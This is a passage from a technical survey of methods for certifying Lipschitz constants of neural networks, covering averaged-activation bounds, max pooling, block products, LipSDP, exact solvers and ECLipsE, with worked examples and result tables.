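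The proof uses the same expansion as the one for θ, with Λ = ½(I + Z) at each activation. Since Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1, each entry of |W_2| |Z| |W_1| is at most the corresponding entry of |W_2| |W_1|, so we can leave Z out.

In the diagonal network, both terms are 3, so the combined bound is 3. In the cancelling network, |W_2W_1| is 0 and |W_2| |W_1| is 2, so the combined bound is their average, 1. The bound is exact for both networks, although computing it requires no search over patterns.

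The number of terms still doubles with each activation, as it does in the direct formula for θ. A recursion avoids this if we average the matrices before taking the norm. Set

- B_1 = |W_1|
- B_2 = ½|W_2|B_1 + ½|W_2W_1|
- B_3 = ½|W_3|B_2 + ¼|W_3W_2|B_1 + ¼|W_3W_2W_1|

and continue in the same way. Every entry of W_mΛ_{m−1}···Λ_1W_1 is, in absolute value, at most the matching entry of B_m. Hence ‖B_m‖ is a Lipschitz bound, and by the triangle inequality it is at most the combined bound. The recursion needs the matrices themselves, so it suits dense layers better than convolutions.

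### Which comparisons depend on the norm

The absolute-value bound and the combined bound are both valid in the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, and the combined bound is never larger than the absolute-value bound because each entry of |W_2W_1| is at most the matching entry of |W_2| |W_1|. However, neither is guaranteed to improve on the layer product. That guarantee requires ‖ |W| ‖ = ‖W‖, which holds in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

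The ℓ∞ norm measures a change by its largest coordinate, and the matching norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The ℓ1 norm measures a change by the sum of the sizes of its coordinates, and its matrix norm is the largest column sum of absolute values. Neither matrix norm depends on the signs of the entries. In these two norms Pintore and Després obtain

true constant ≤ K ≤ combined bound ≤ the smaller of θ and the absolute-value bound ≤ layer product.

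In the ℓ2 norm, replacing a matrix's entries with their absolute values can increase its norm. Pintore and Després give the matrix A = [1 1; −1 1], whose rows are perpendicular. Its norm is √2, but the norm of |A| is 2. If W_1 = A and W_2 is the identity, then K, θ and the layer product all equal √2, while the absolute-value bound and the combined bound both equal 2.

The gap widens with the size of the matrix. A 256 × 256 matrix of independent standard normal entries has a spectral norm of about 32, and taking absolute values of the entries raises it to about 205. The absolute-value bound is therefore usually useless in ℓ2 for wide layers with weights of mixed sign. A user who needs an ℓ2 certificate can still benefit somewhat by taking, for each set of cuts, the smaller of the product of norms in θ and the norm in the combined bound. Both bound the same term from above, so the result is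 valid and never larger than θ.

### Random networks and networks for x²

Pintore and Després repeated the random-network test in the ℓ∞ norm and computed all of these bounds. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the layer product. The SeqLip column gives the bound from Scaman and Virmaux's method, which splits every weight matrix in two and searches the patterns of one activation at a time.

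| | K | θ | SeqLip | Absolute-value bound | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Maximum | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The combined bound has the lowest average of the four bounds that avoid a full search, although it is still twice K. The absolute-value bound is worse than θ on average and varies more between networks. According to the paper's text, SeqLip has the smallest ratio, but this is true only of the single lowest value, which is 0.1597 for SeqLip and 0.1604 for the combined bound. Computing SeqLip takes time exponential in the width of the widest layer, so Scaman and Virmaux approximate it for larger networks.

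The sawtooth networks that approximate x² allow a comparison with the true constant, which is 2 − 2^(−n) with n ReLU layers.

| ReLU layers | True constant | Layer product | θ | SeqLip | Absolute-value bound | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 33 | 6.92 | 6.46 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 6 | 1.984 | 2,049 | 66.0 | 49.2 | 7 | 1.984 |

The smallest of these networks is easy to check. It computes

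x − ¼ + ¼ReLU(2x − 1) + ¼ReLU(1 − 2x),

with a third unit to carry x. Its W_1 is the column (2, −2, 1) and its W_2 the row (¼, ¼, 1), with ℓ∞ norms 2 and 1.5. The product W_2W_1 is ½ − ½ + 1 = 1, and |W_2| |W_1| is ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, so the combined bound is 1.5. The steepest part of the function, where x is above ½, has exactly this slope.

The same calculation explains the deeper networks. The sawtooth with r doublings enters the sum divided by 4^r. The absolute values of its paths add up to 4^r, so it contributes 1 to the absolute-value bound, which therefore grows by 1 with each layer. In the combined bound, its paths contribute only if the network is cut at all r of its activations, since any join gives a product of zero. This is true of a fraction 1/2^r of the sets of cuts, so the sawtooth contributes 1/2^r, which is also its largest slope after the division by 4^r.

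The exactness depends on how the network represents the function. The hat function that generates the sawtooth can also be written as

ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2),

and then W_1 is (2, 4) and W_2 is (1, −1). The slopes of the function are still 2 and −2. The combined bound is ½(2 + 6) = 4, and K is also 4, because it includes the pattern with the second unit on and the first off, which never occurs. With this version of the hat in the networks for x², the combined bound grows linearly with depth and the other computable bounds grow exponentially.

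Pintore and Després built a third family of networks, which approximate the product xy for x and y between −1 and 1. The slope of xy over this range is at most 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, but every bound they computed, including the combined one, grew exponentially with depth. They tried two ways to write the building blocks, and the more symmetric version gave smaller bounds, although its widest layers had 42 units instead of 33. They could not compute SeqLip at these widths.

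### Max pooling as matrices

Max pooling isn't coordinate-wise, so K and the bounds derived from it need another description of it. Pintore and Després offer two. Their explicit method starts from

max(x_1, x_2) = ½(x_1 + x_2) + ½|x_1 − x_2|.

This has the same form as the ReLU identity behind θ. It is half the sum of the fixed row (1, 1) and the fixed row (1, −1) multiplied by a sign that depends on the input. Larger windows need repeated pairwise steps. A 2 × 2 window takes one step along the rows and another along the columns, and each step counts as an extra activation that doubles the number of terms.

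The implicit method treats the whole window at once. If x_M is the largest of n entries, then

max(x_1, …, x_n) = ½(sum of all entries) + ½(x_M − sum of the other entries).

The second half is a row of −1s with a single +1 whose position depends on the input. Every entry has absolute value 1 regardless of that position, so the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of this half are known in advance.

Both methods can overstate the Lipschitz constant of max pooling. In the ℓ∞ norm the true constant is 1, because the maximum of a window changes by no more than the entry that changes most. But the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have ℓ∞ norm 2, so the explicit bound for one pairwise step is ½·2 + ½·2 = 2. For a 2 × 2 window both methods give 4. For a 3 × 3 window the implicit method gives 9 and the explicit method, with four steps, gives 16. In the ℓ1 norm the rows have norm 1 and both methods give the exact constant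 when windows don't overlap, so Pintore and Després recommend ℓ1.

They tested the bounds on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each network has two convolutions, each followed by pooling, and then two dense layers. Model A uses average pooling after the first convolution and max pooling after the second. Model B uses max pooling in both places, and model C is model B with twice as many filters and hidden neurons. The ℓ1 bounds with the implicit method, for networks trained without regularisation, are:

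| Model | Layer product | θ | Absolute-value bound | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,172 | 406 | 802 | 235 |
| B | 8,916 | 1,759 | 3,190 | 995 |
| C | 13,480 | 2,488 | 3,790 | 1,216 |

The combined bound is 9 to 11 times smaller than the layer product and less than 60% of θ. Adding a penalty on large weights lowers every bound. For model C, the combined bound falls to 422 with a penalty of 0.001 and to 123 with a penalty of 0.01. Test accuracy stays between 97% and 98% with the weaker penalty and is between 95% and 97% with the stronger one. Pintore and Després give no lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constants of these networks, so the upper bounds can be compared with each other, but it is unclear how tight any of them is.

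In every reported case, the explicit method gave much larger bounds than the implicit one. Even the explicit method's combined bound was larger than the implicit layer product. Part of this gap probably comes from the implementation. In the ℓ1 norm, the explicit layer product is 40,000 times the implicit one for model B and 640,000 times for model C, at every penalty strength. These factors are (2·5·2·10)² and (2·10·2·20)², where 5, 10 and 20 are the numbers of channels that enter the pooling layers. Max pooling handles each channel separately, so its norm should not depend on the number of channels. The explicit pooling matrices in the experiment seem to add up different channels, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the explicit method itself.

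The ℓ∞ results have a different problem. The implicit layer product contains a factor of 4 for each max-pooling layer, although max pooling never increases ℓ∞ distances. If we simply use 1 for these layers, the layer product drops by a factor of 4 for model A and 16 for the other two:

| Model | Layer product as reported | Layer product with pooling counted as 1 | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
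| A | 76,020 | 19,005 | 8,197 |
| B | 392,500 | 24,531 | 33,280 |
| C | 638,800 | 39,925 | 38,320 |

For model B the corrected layer product is smaller than the combined bound, and for model C the two are almost equal. With either penalty on the weights, the corrected layer product is smaller for both models. In this norm, with two max-pooling layers, writing the pooling as matrices loosens the bound about as much as the treatment of signs and cuts tightens it.

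## Certifying blocks and multiplying their constants

The search behind K and the algorithms that find the exact constant work only on small networks, whereas θ applies to networks of any depth but can be loose. One compromise is to split a network into blocks of consecutive layers, certify each block with a method that needs too much computation to run on the whole network, and multiply the resulting bounds.

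Suppose that block k increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor L_k. The product of the L_k is then a Lipschitz bound for the whole network, and the layer-product bound is the special case with one layer per block. Different methods can certify different blocks, provided that the norm on each block's output is the same as the norm on the next block's input. Each L_k must be a proven upper bound, because an estimate that is too low could make the product invalid.

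An activation at the end of a block never increases distances, so we can leave it out when we certify the block. If we split the three-layer network W_3R_2W_2R_1W_1 after layer 2, we certify W_2R_1W_1 and multiply the certified constant by ‖W_3‖. The bound then uses only the fact that R_2 is nonexpansive.

### What a split costs

For θ we can calculate the cost exactly. θ is the expected product of norms when we cut the network after each layer i with probability α_i. A split after layer i makes that cut certain, which is the same as setting α_i = 1. The cuts on either side are independent, so the expectation factors:

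θ with α_i = 1 equals θ(W_m, …, W_{i+1}) · θ(W_i, …, W_1).

Splitting the network into two blocks discards the averagedness of the activation at the split, which amounts to setting its α_i to 1. Since θ never falls as α_i grows, the product of the block values is at least the joint θ.

To see how much this loses, let P be the product of the two block values, and let A be θ for the network in which the single matrix W_{i+1}W_i replaces the two matrices at the split. The joint value is

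θ = α_i P + (1−α_i) A.

Since A is nonnegative, P is at most θ/α_i, so one split at a ReLU at most doubles the bound θ. In the three-layer diagonal network, splitting after layer 2 gives P = 6 · 3 = 18. Merging the last two layers into W_3W_2 gives A = 9, and the joint θ is the average of P and A, 13.5.

If we use exact block constants instead, the first two layers have constant 3 and the third has norm 3, so the product is 9, which is the network's true constant. Tight certificates for blocks can therefore give a better bound than a loose certificate for the whole network. Combettes and Pesquet write that their analysis gives tighter constants than bounds for groups of layers, but this holds only if the group bounds are as loose as θ or the layer product.

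Multiplying block constants can give a loose bound even when each constant is exact. If we split the two-layer diagonal network between its layers, each block is a single matrix, and the exact block constants give only the layer product. With each 3 replaced by 100, that product is 10,000, while the joint θ is 5,050 and the true constant is 100. The product of exact block constants can therefore exceed the true constant by an arbitrarily large factor.

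### LipSDP as a block solver

The usual solver for a block is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It starts from the slope limits of the activation. If a unit's input changes by d_i and its output by e_i, and its slopes lie between s and M, then

(e_i − s d_i)(M d_i − e_i) ≥ 0.

For the ReLU this becomes e_i(d_i − e_i) ≥ 0, as before.

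Take a network with one hidden layer, and let x be the difference between two inputs. The change that reaches the activation is d = W_1x, and the output changes by W_2e. We want the smallest ρ for which ‖W_2e‖² ≤ ρ‖x‖². Choose a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 for each unit and require that

ρ‖x‖² − ‖W_2e‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i e_i(d_i − e_i) for all vectors x and e.

For any change e that the activation can produce, the right-hand side is at least zero, so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The requirement covers every x and e, including those that no activation produces, and this makes it easy to check. Substituting d = W_1x turns it into a statement about one matrix:

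[ρI, −W_1ᵀT; −TW_1, 2T − W_2ᵀW_2] has no negative eigenvalue,

where T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program. For deeper networks, we add the weighted inequalities of all hidden layers, and the matrix gains a row and a column of blocks for each layer.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer a version with one multiplier per unit, LipSDP-Neuron, and a faster version with one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Layer. In the diagonal network the matrix separates into one 2 × 2 matrix per coordinate, and the conditions are

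ρ ≥ 9λ_1²/(2λ_1 − 1) and ρ ≥ λ_2²/(2λ_2 − 9).

The smallest value of both expressions is 9, reached at λ_1 = 1 for the first and λ_2 = 9 for the second. With a separate multiplier for each unit, the bound is therefore √9 = 3, the true constant. The best multipliers are the squares of the weights that follow each unit, so they account for how much a change in that unit affects later layers. If both units must share one multiplier, the best choice is λ = 5, where both expressions equal 25, and the bound is 5.

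In the cancelling network, both versions give 1, the true constant, with λ = 1 for both units.

LipSDP-Neuron can't give a bound below K, because for any diagonal matrix Λ of slopes between 0 and 1, the change e = Λd satisfies every slope inequality and the bound must cover it. Like K, LipSDP ignores the biases. In the 2019 experiments on five-hidden-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron was tighter than θ and SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants, but they compare against ‖W_m···W_1‖, which they call a lower bound. It is a lower bound on K but not always on the true constant. For ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), ‖W_m···W_1‖ and K are both 2, while the true constant is 1. The experiments are good evidence that LipSDP-Neuron came close to K, but not necessarily to the true constant.

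### A version that is not sound

The 2019 paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, which couples pairs of units with additional multipliers. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed by counterexample that LipSDP-Network's bounds can be invalid. The counterexample is a tanh network with two hidden units that closely follows a cosine. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the coupled program accepts arbitrarily small bounds.

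The cancelling network shows the error too. The coupled inequality assumes that e_1 − e_2 lies between 0 and d_1 − d_2, which would be correct if the two units moved between the same two points on the activation's curve. But in the cancelling network both inputs can change by 1 while only one unit is on, so d_1 − d_2 is 0 and e_1 − e_2 is 1. With T = [1, −1; −1, 1], TW_1 is zero and 2T − W_2ᵀW_2 equals T, which has no negative eigenvalue. The program therefore accepts ρ = 0 for a network whose constant is 1. The error does not affect the versions with one multiplier per unit or per layer.

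### How LipSDP compares with θ

For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer is never worse than θ. The proof uses the S-lemma, a result about two quadratic functions p and q. If p(z) ≥ 0 wherever q(z) ≥ 0, and q is positive somewhere, then there is a number λ ≥ 0 for which p(z) ≥ λq(z) everywhere.

Let z consist of x and e, and set

- q(z) = 2e·(W_1x − e)
- p(z) = θ²‖x‖² − ‖W_2e‖²

The condition q ≥ 0 is firm nonexpansiveness. The derivation of θ uses only this property of the activation, so p ≥ 0 wherever q ≥ 0. If W_1 is not zero, q is positive at e = ½W_1x for some x. The S-lemma then gives a λ with p ≥ λq everywhere, which is the LipSDP-Layer condition with ρ = θ². The program's optimal ρ is therefore at most θ².

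The same argument works if we replace θ with any other number that bounds the network for all firmly nonexpansive activations. LipSDP-Layer thus gives the best bound that firm nonexpansiveness alone allows, which is why it gives 5 on the diagonal network.

Two hidden layers give two quadratic inequalities, one for each activation, and the S-lemma covers only one. An inequality can follow from two quadratic conditions even when no weighted sum of them proves it. The argument therefore does not rule out a deeper network on which LipSDP-Layer gives a worse bound than θ. On the three-layer diagonal network, LipSDP-Layer gives a better bound, about 10.6 compared with 13.5 for θ, with multipliers of about 17.2 and 6.5.

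Splitting never tightens LipSDP either. Suppose that ρ_1 certifies the block before a split and ρ_2 the block after it, and let d and e be the changes on the two sides of the activation at the split. Multiply the first block's inequality by ρ_2 and add the second block's. What remains at the split is

ρ_2(‖d‖² − ‖e‖²) = ρ_2‖d − e‖² + 2ρ_2 e·(d − e).

The last term is the slope inequality of this activation with the multiplier ρ_2 for every unit. The sum is therefore a valid LipSDP certificate for the whole network with ρ = ρ_1ρ_2. The solver can usually improve on it because the term ρ_2‖d − e‖² is left over. On the three-layer diagonal network, LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 5 · 3 = 15 with a split after layer 2 and 10.6 without a split.

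### LipSDP on sub-networks

Splitting a network into blocks is still useful because it reduces solving time. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests on a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 28 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the time by nine, slightly more than the factor of eight that cubic growth would give.

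They then tested deep networks with 100 units per layer, split into sub-networks of five layers:

| Hidden layers | Hidden units | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 20 s | 3 s |
| 50 | 5,000 | 87 s | 26 s |
| 100 | 10,000 | 136 s | 40 s |
| 500 | 50,000 | 708 s | 216 s |

Certification time grows at most linearly with the number of blocks, and the blocks can be certified in parallel because they share no weights. If the time for a single program kept growing with the cube of the number of units, 50,000 units would take more than a month.

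### Splitting convolutional layers by width

Splitting by depth doesn't help if a single layer is already too large. A convolution with five output channels on a 28 × 28 image can have nearly 3,000 units. Sulehman and Mu (2024), in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, therefore also split each sub-network by width. They divide its output image into a d × d grid of tiles. Each tile depends only on a patch of the input image, so it is the output of a much smaller network, which LipSDP can certify. If L_ij is the constant of tile (i, j), their bound for the sub-network is

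(Σ L_ij⁴)^(1/4).

The bounds of successive sub-networks are then multiplied as usual.

When patches overlap, as they normally do, this formula can fall below the true Lipschitz constant, so it is not a certificate. The proof concatenates the patches and takes the norm of the resulting vector, which counts shared pixels more than once. For example, each of the two outputs of F(x) = (x, x) has constant 1, so the formula gives 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19, but the true constant is √2 ≈ 1.41. A safe version sums L_ij² over all the tiles that each pixel feeds, then takes the square root of the largest sum. For F, this gives √2.

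On a grid of d × d tiles, the safe value is at most √d times the published one, but even that can matter. Sulehman and Mu trained one network on handwritten digits, with two convolutions and a dense layer, and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with five convolutions and two dense layers:

| Network | Layer product | Published block bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91.31 | 65.84 | 864 s |
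| CIFAR-10 | 3.73 × 10^8 | 1.48 × 10^6 | 445 s |

For the digits network, the largest program had 1,304 inputs and hidden units, which matches a split into four tiles of 10 × 10 outputs, each fed by an 18 × 18 patch. The central pixels then feed all four tiles, which share the same weights and so have the same constant. The safe formula is √2 times larger, which raises the bound to 93.1, slightly worse than the layer product. For the CIFAR-10 network, the reported sizes suggest grids of three or four tiles per side. The correction is then at most a factor of 2 per sub-network, which is too small to cancel a 250-fold improvement.

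In their tests on random networks, the bound for a network with seven convolutions generally became looser as the number of sub-networks rose from two to five. The correction would probably strengthen this trend, since each sub-network adds its own factor. Splitting by width as well as depth reduced the solving time by 55% on average while giving similar bounds. Grids with fewer tiles gave tighter values. Among grids with three tiles per side, the one with the most unequal tiles gave the tightest value and took the longest to solve. These comparisons between grids are less reliable, because the formula understates the bound by different amounts for different grids.

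### Exact solvers

An exact solver removes all the slack within a block. *LipBaB* marks each ReLU as on, off or undecided over the input region, and gives undecided units the slope interval from 0 to 1. Multiplying the weight matrices by these intervals gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. The largest absolute values in these ranges form a matrix whose norm is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The algorithm then takes the region with the highest bound, splits it by the sign of one undecided unit's input, and bounds both parts again. It stops when the region with the highest bound has no undecided units, because the bound there is exact. The number of subproblems is less than twice the number of linear regions.

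On a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 30 units and inputs between 0 and 0.1, the ℓ2 bound was 139.8 after 0.2 seconds and 30.7 after 19 seconds. The exact value, 19.5, took 79 seconds to compute.

Splittgerber extends the method to any continuous piecewise linear activation, including MaxMin. The paper reports these times for constants over the whole input space:

| Hidden layers | ReLU | MaxMin |
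|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | 37 s | 2 s |
| 16, 16 | 21 s | 358 s |
| 24, 24 | not finished in 12 hours | 377 s |
| 20, 16, 8 | 10.9 hours | not finished in 24 hours |

Exact solvers can handle a few dozen units, compared with thousands for LipSDP. Running time also depends on the data and the activation, so block size does not predict it well.

For the ReLU network with two layers of 12 units, the exact constant is 1.74, LipSDP-Neuron gives 1.84 and the layer product is 5.86, so an exact solver would improve little on LipSDP. It could improve more on the MaxMin network with two layers of 16 units, where the exact constant is 4.49 and LipSDP with sorting constraints gives 8.83. Most of Splittgerber's other LipSDP values for ReLU networks come from LipSDP-Network, which is unsound. In two cases they are below the exact constant (1.30 against 1.74, and 5,895 against 10,802). Splittgerber calls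 the first value implausible, and the counterexample from 2020 shows how such values can arise.

Constants are faster to compute over smaller input regions. For the MaxMin network with two layers of 24 units, the constant over the whole space is 4.23. If every input coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant is 3.32 and takes 5 seconds to compute. We can multiply such local constants only if each block's region contains every signal that the earlier blocks can send it. This requires the additional step of bounding those signals, and loose bounds make the later regions large again.

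Other solvers also work on limited regions. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) uses mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case but has linear relaxations that trade accuracy for speed. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, bound the constant near a chosen input with a semidefinite program and add a test that can confirm the bound is exact. With hundreds of ReLUs, the program becomes too large to solve, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near that input.

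### Where to split and how long to make the blocks

Add a fourth matrix, diag(1, 3), to the three-layer diagonal network, so that the matrices alternate. The true constant is still 9. The bound depends on where the splits fall as well as on how many there are:

| Splits | θ on each block | Exact constant of each block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.25 | 9 |
| After layer 2 | 36 | 9 |
| After layer 1 | 40.5 | 27 |
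| After layers 1 and 3 | 54 | 27 |
| After every layer | 81 | 81 |

A split after layer 2 does not loosen the exact method's bound, because W_2W_1 is 3 times the identity and the first block stretches both coordinates equally. A split after layer 1 separates two matrices that stretch different coordinates.

This suggests computing ‖W_{i+1}W_i‖ / (‖W_{i+1}‖ ‖W_i‖) at each possible split point and splitting where the ratio is closest to 1. The ratio ignores ReLU switching and the effect of more distant layers, so it is only a guide.

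Some splits leave θ unchanged. θ is always split after max pooling or GroupSort, so dividing AlexNet into four blocks at its three max-pooling layers does not change it. Splitting at a layer with a single unit also leaves θ unchanged, because the matrix before that layer is a row, the matrix after it is a column, and the norm of a column times a row is the product of their norms. Both θ and K then equal the products of their block values.

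A rough model suggests that longer blocks improve the bound most in deep networks. Suppose that each activation inside a block multiplies the bound by 0.8, about what θ gains per layer for large random matrices with ReLUs, and that an activation at a split between blocks gives no such gain. A 100-layer network has 80 of these factors when divided into blocks of five layers, and 90 with blocks of ten. The longer blocks therefore make the bound about nine times smaller, since 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11. If solving time grows with the cube of the block length, each block takes eight times as long, but there are half as many, so the total work quadruples. In a ten-layer network, going from two blocks to one also quadruples the work, but it removes only one split and lowers the bound by 20%.

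*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the constraint instead of the network. Most entries in LipSDP's matrix are zero because each hidden layer interacts only with its neighbours. The paper's method, Chordal-LipSDP, uses this pattern to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent collection of smaller ones. It loses no accuracy, and its speed advantage grows with depth, but width is still a problem. Sulehman and Mu point out that the experiments used networks with two inputs and at most 50 units per layer, and that the equations linking the smaller constraints can cancel the gain in speed.

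## Passing a matrix from layer to layer

A block product passes a single number from each block to the next. In the diagonal network, that number is 3 after the first layer, because inputs that differ by at most 1 produce signals that differ by at most 3. The number doesn't include direction, so the bound has to allow for a change of (0, 3), which the second layer would stretch to (0, 9). But after the first matrix, diag(3, 1), the second coordinate can differ by at most 1. The possible changes fill an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1, which the second layer stretches into a disc of radius 3, so the true constant is 3.

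A matrix can describe an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) passes such a matrix from layer to layer, replacing LipSDP's one large matrix inequality with a small problem for each layer.

### The recursion

Let x be the difference between two inputs, and let e_i be the resulting change after the activation of layer i, with e_0 = x. Suppose we already have a matrix M_{i−1}, with only positive eigenvalues, for which

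‖x‖² ≥ e_{i−1}ᵀM_{i−1}e_{i−1}

holds for every pair of inputs. At the start, M_0 = I works. To get through layer i, we use LipSDP's slope inequality with a diagonal matrix Λ_i of non-negative multipliers:

e_iᵀΛ_i(W_ie_{i−1} − e_i) ≥ 0.

Subtracting a non-negative quantity from the smaller side keeps the first inequality true, so

‖x‖² ≥ e_{i−1}ᵀM_{i−1}e_{i−1} − e_iᵀΛ_iW_ie_{i−1} + e_iᵀΛ_ie_i.

The right-hand side is a convex quadratic function of e_{i−1}, and it is smallest at e_{i−1} = ½M_{i−1}⁻¹W_iᵀΛ_ie_i. Substituting this value eliminates e_{i−1} and leaves ‖x‖² ≥ e_iᵀM_ie_i, with

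M_i = Λ_i − ¼Λ_iW_iM_{i−1}⁻¹W_iᵀΛ_i.

After the last activation, the output changes by W_me_{m−1}. The longest such vector with e_{m−1}ᵀM_{m−1}e_{m−1} ≤ 1 gives the Lipschitz bound

L = √‖W_mM_{m−1}⁻¹W_mᵀ‖.

Xu and Sivaranjani derive the same recursion from LipSDP's matrix. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal, meaning that its nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal or next to it. Eliminating the blocks one after another, as in Gaussian elimination, leaves the matrices M_0, M_1, … on the diagonal. The large matrix has only positive eigenvalues exactly when each of these blocks does, so multipliers satisfy the large inequality exactly when they satisfy the sequence of small ones.

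### Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time

Write E_i for W_iM_{i−1}⁻¹W_iᵀ, so that M_i = Λ_i − ¼Λ_iE_iΛ_i. By the final formula, √‖E_i‖ is a Lipschitz bound for the network cut off after W_i. ECLipsE chooses Λ_i to make the next of these bounds, √‖E_{i+1}‖, as small as possible. It maximises a number c subject to

M_i − cW_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} has no negative eigenvalue,

and then ‖E_{i+1}‖ = 1/c. This condition is quadratic in Λ_i, but it is equivalent to one that is linear in Λ_i and c:

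[Λ_i − cW_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1}, ½Λ_iE_i^(1/2); ½E_i^(1/2)Λ_i, I] has no negative eigenvalue.

The result is a semidefinite program whose unknowns are c and one multiplier for each unit of the layer.

The changes e with eᵀM_ie ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and those with c‖W_{i+1}e‖² ≤ 1 form a second region that shrinks as c grows. The best c is the largest for which the second region still contains the ellipsoid, at which point the two touch. Xu and Sivaranjani instead draw each matrix as the image of the unit ball under it, and shrink the image for M_i until it touches the image for W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1}. They call this containment equivalent to the matrix inequality, but it is sufficient but not necessary, so their picture is only approximate.

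In the diagonal network, E_1 is diag(9, 1). The best multipliers are 2/9 and 2, which give M_1 = diag(1/9, 1). This matrix describes an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1, and the bound is 3, the true constant. In the cancelling network, both multipliers approach 2 and M_1 approaches [1, −1; −1, 1]. In the limit, the inequality becomes ‖x‖² ≥ (e_1 − e_2)², and the ellipse becomes an infinite strip that limits only the difference e_1 − e_2, which is the network's output. The bound tends to 1, the true constant, but M_1 has no inverse at the limit, so the algorithm has to stop just short of it.

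For two weight matrices, ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron, because there is no later layer for the choice of Λ_1 to affect. In deeper networks, ECLipsE chooses each Λ_i greedily, optimizing for W_{i+1} and ignoring later matrices. This can loosen the bound, as in the four-layer diagonal network whose matrices alternate between diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3). At the second activation, ECLipsE uses only W_3 = diag(3, 1), and every M_2 = diag(1/9, t) with t between 1/81 and 1/9 gives the same optimal c. But the last matrix triples the second coordinate, so the final bound is 9, the true constant, for t = 1/9 and 27 for t = 1/81.

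Xu and Sivaranjani justify the greedy choice by showing that if E_i shrinks uniformly, the next layer has more multipliers to choose from and E_{i+1} can shrink too. They acknowledge that a different Λ_{i−1} also changes the shape of E_i, and call the resulting loss unavoidable but minor. Their tests on random networks support this, since ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher than LipSDP-Neuron's wherever LipSDP-Neuron finished.

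### A closed formula for each layer

ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs entirely. It uses one multiplier per layer, Λ_i = λ_iI, and sets

λ_i = 2 / ‖E_i‖.

This λ_i maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of M_i, λ_i − λ_i²‖E_i‖/4, and the maximum is 1/‖E_i‖. The half-axes of the ellipsoid are the inverse square roots of the eigenvalues, so the rule makes the longest half-axis as short as a single multiplier allows. Its length is √‖E_i‖, the radius of the ball that a product of norms would pass on. The other half-axes are shorter, so the bound never exceeds the layer product. The proof in the paper ends with M_i = I/‖E_i‖, but only the inequality M_i ≥ I/‖E_i‖ holds (meaning the difference has no negative eigenvalue). If equality held, all half-axes would have the same length and the bound would equal the layer product.

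For the first layer of the diagonal network, λ_1 = 2/‖W_1‖² = 2/9. Then M_1 = diag(1/9, 17/81), which describes an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 2.18. The second layer triples the shorter half-axis, so the bound is 6.55. In the cancelling network, λ_1 = 1 and the half-axis along (1, −1) has length 1. The row (1, −1) stretches it by √2, so the bound is 1.41.

| Network | True constant | Layer product | θ | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
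|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, two layers | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6.55 |
| Cancelling | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Diagonal, three layers | 9 | 27 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| diag(3, 2), then diag(2, 3) | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The averaged-activation bound θ is lower than ECLipsE-Fast in the first three rows and higher in the last, so neither bound is always better. In ECLipsE-Fast, no eigenvalue of M_i exceeds λ_i = 2/‖E_i‖, so each activation reduces the squared bound by at most a factor of 2, and the bound by at most √2, compared with 2 for θ. For the sawtooth networks with ten doublings, θ equals the true constant, 1,024, but ECLipsE-Fast cannot go below 32,768.

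### Other closed formulas

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ECLipsE-Fast is one choice among many. M_i has only positive eigenvalues exactly when

Λ_i⁻¹ − ¼E_i has only positive eigenvalues,

so any diagonal matrix that exceeds ¼E_i in this sense gives a valid certificate. They propose four ways to find one without a solver. Written with the multipliers used here, which are twice theirs, the choices are:

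- **ECLipsE-SN** uses λ_i = 2c/‖E_i‖ with any c between 0 and 2. Setting c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast.
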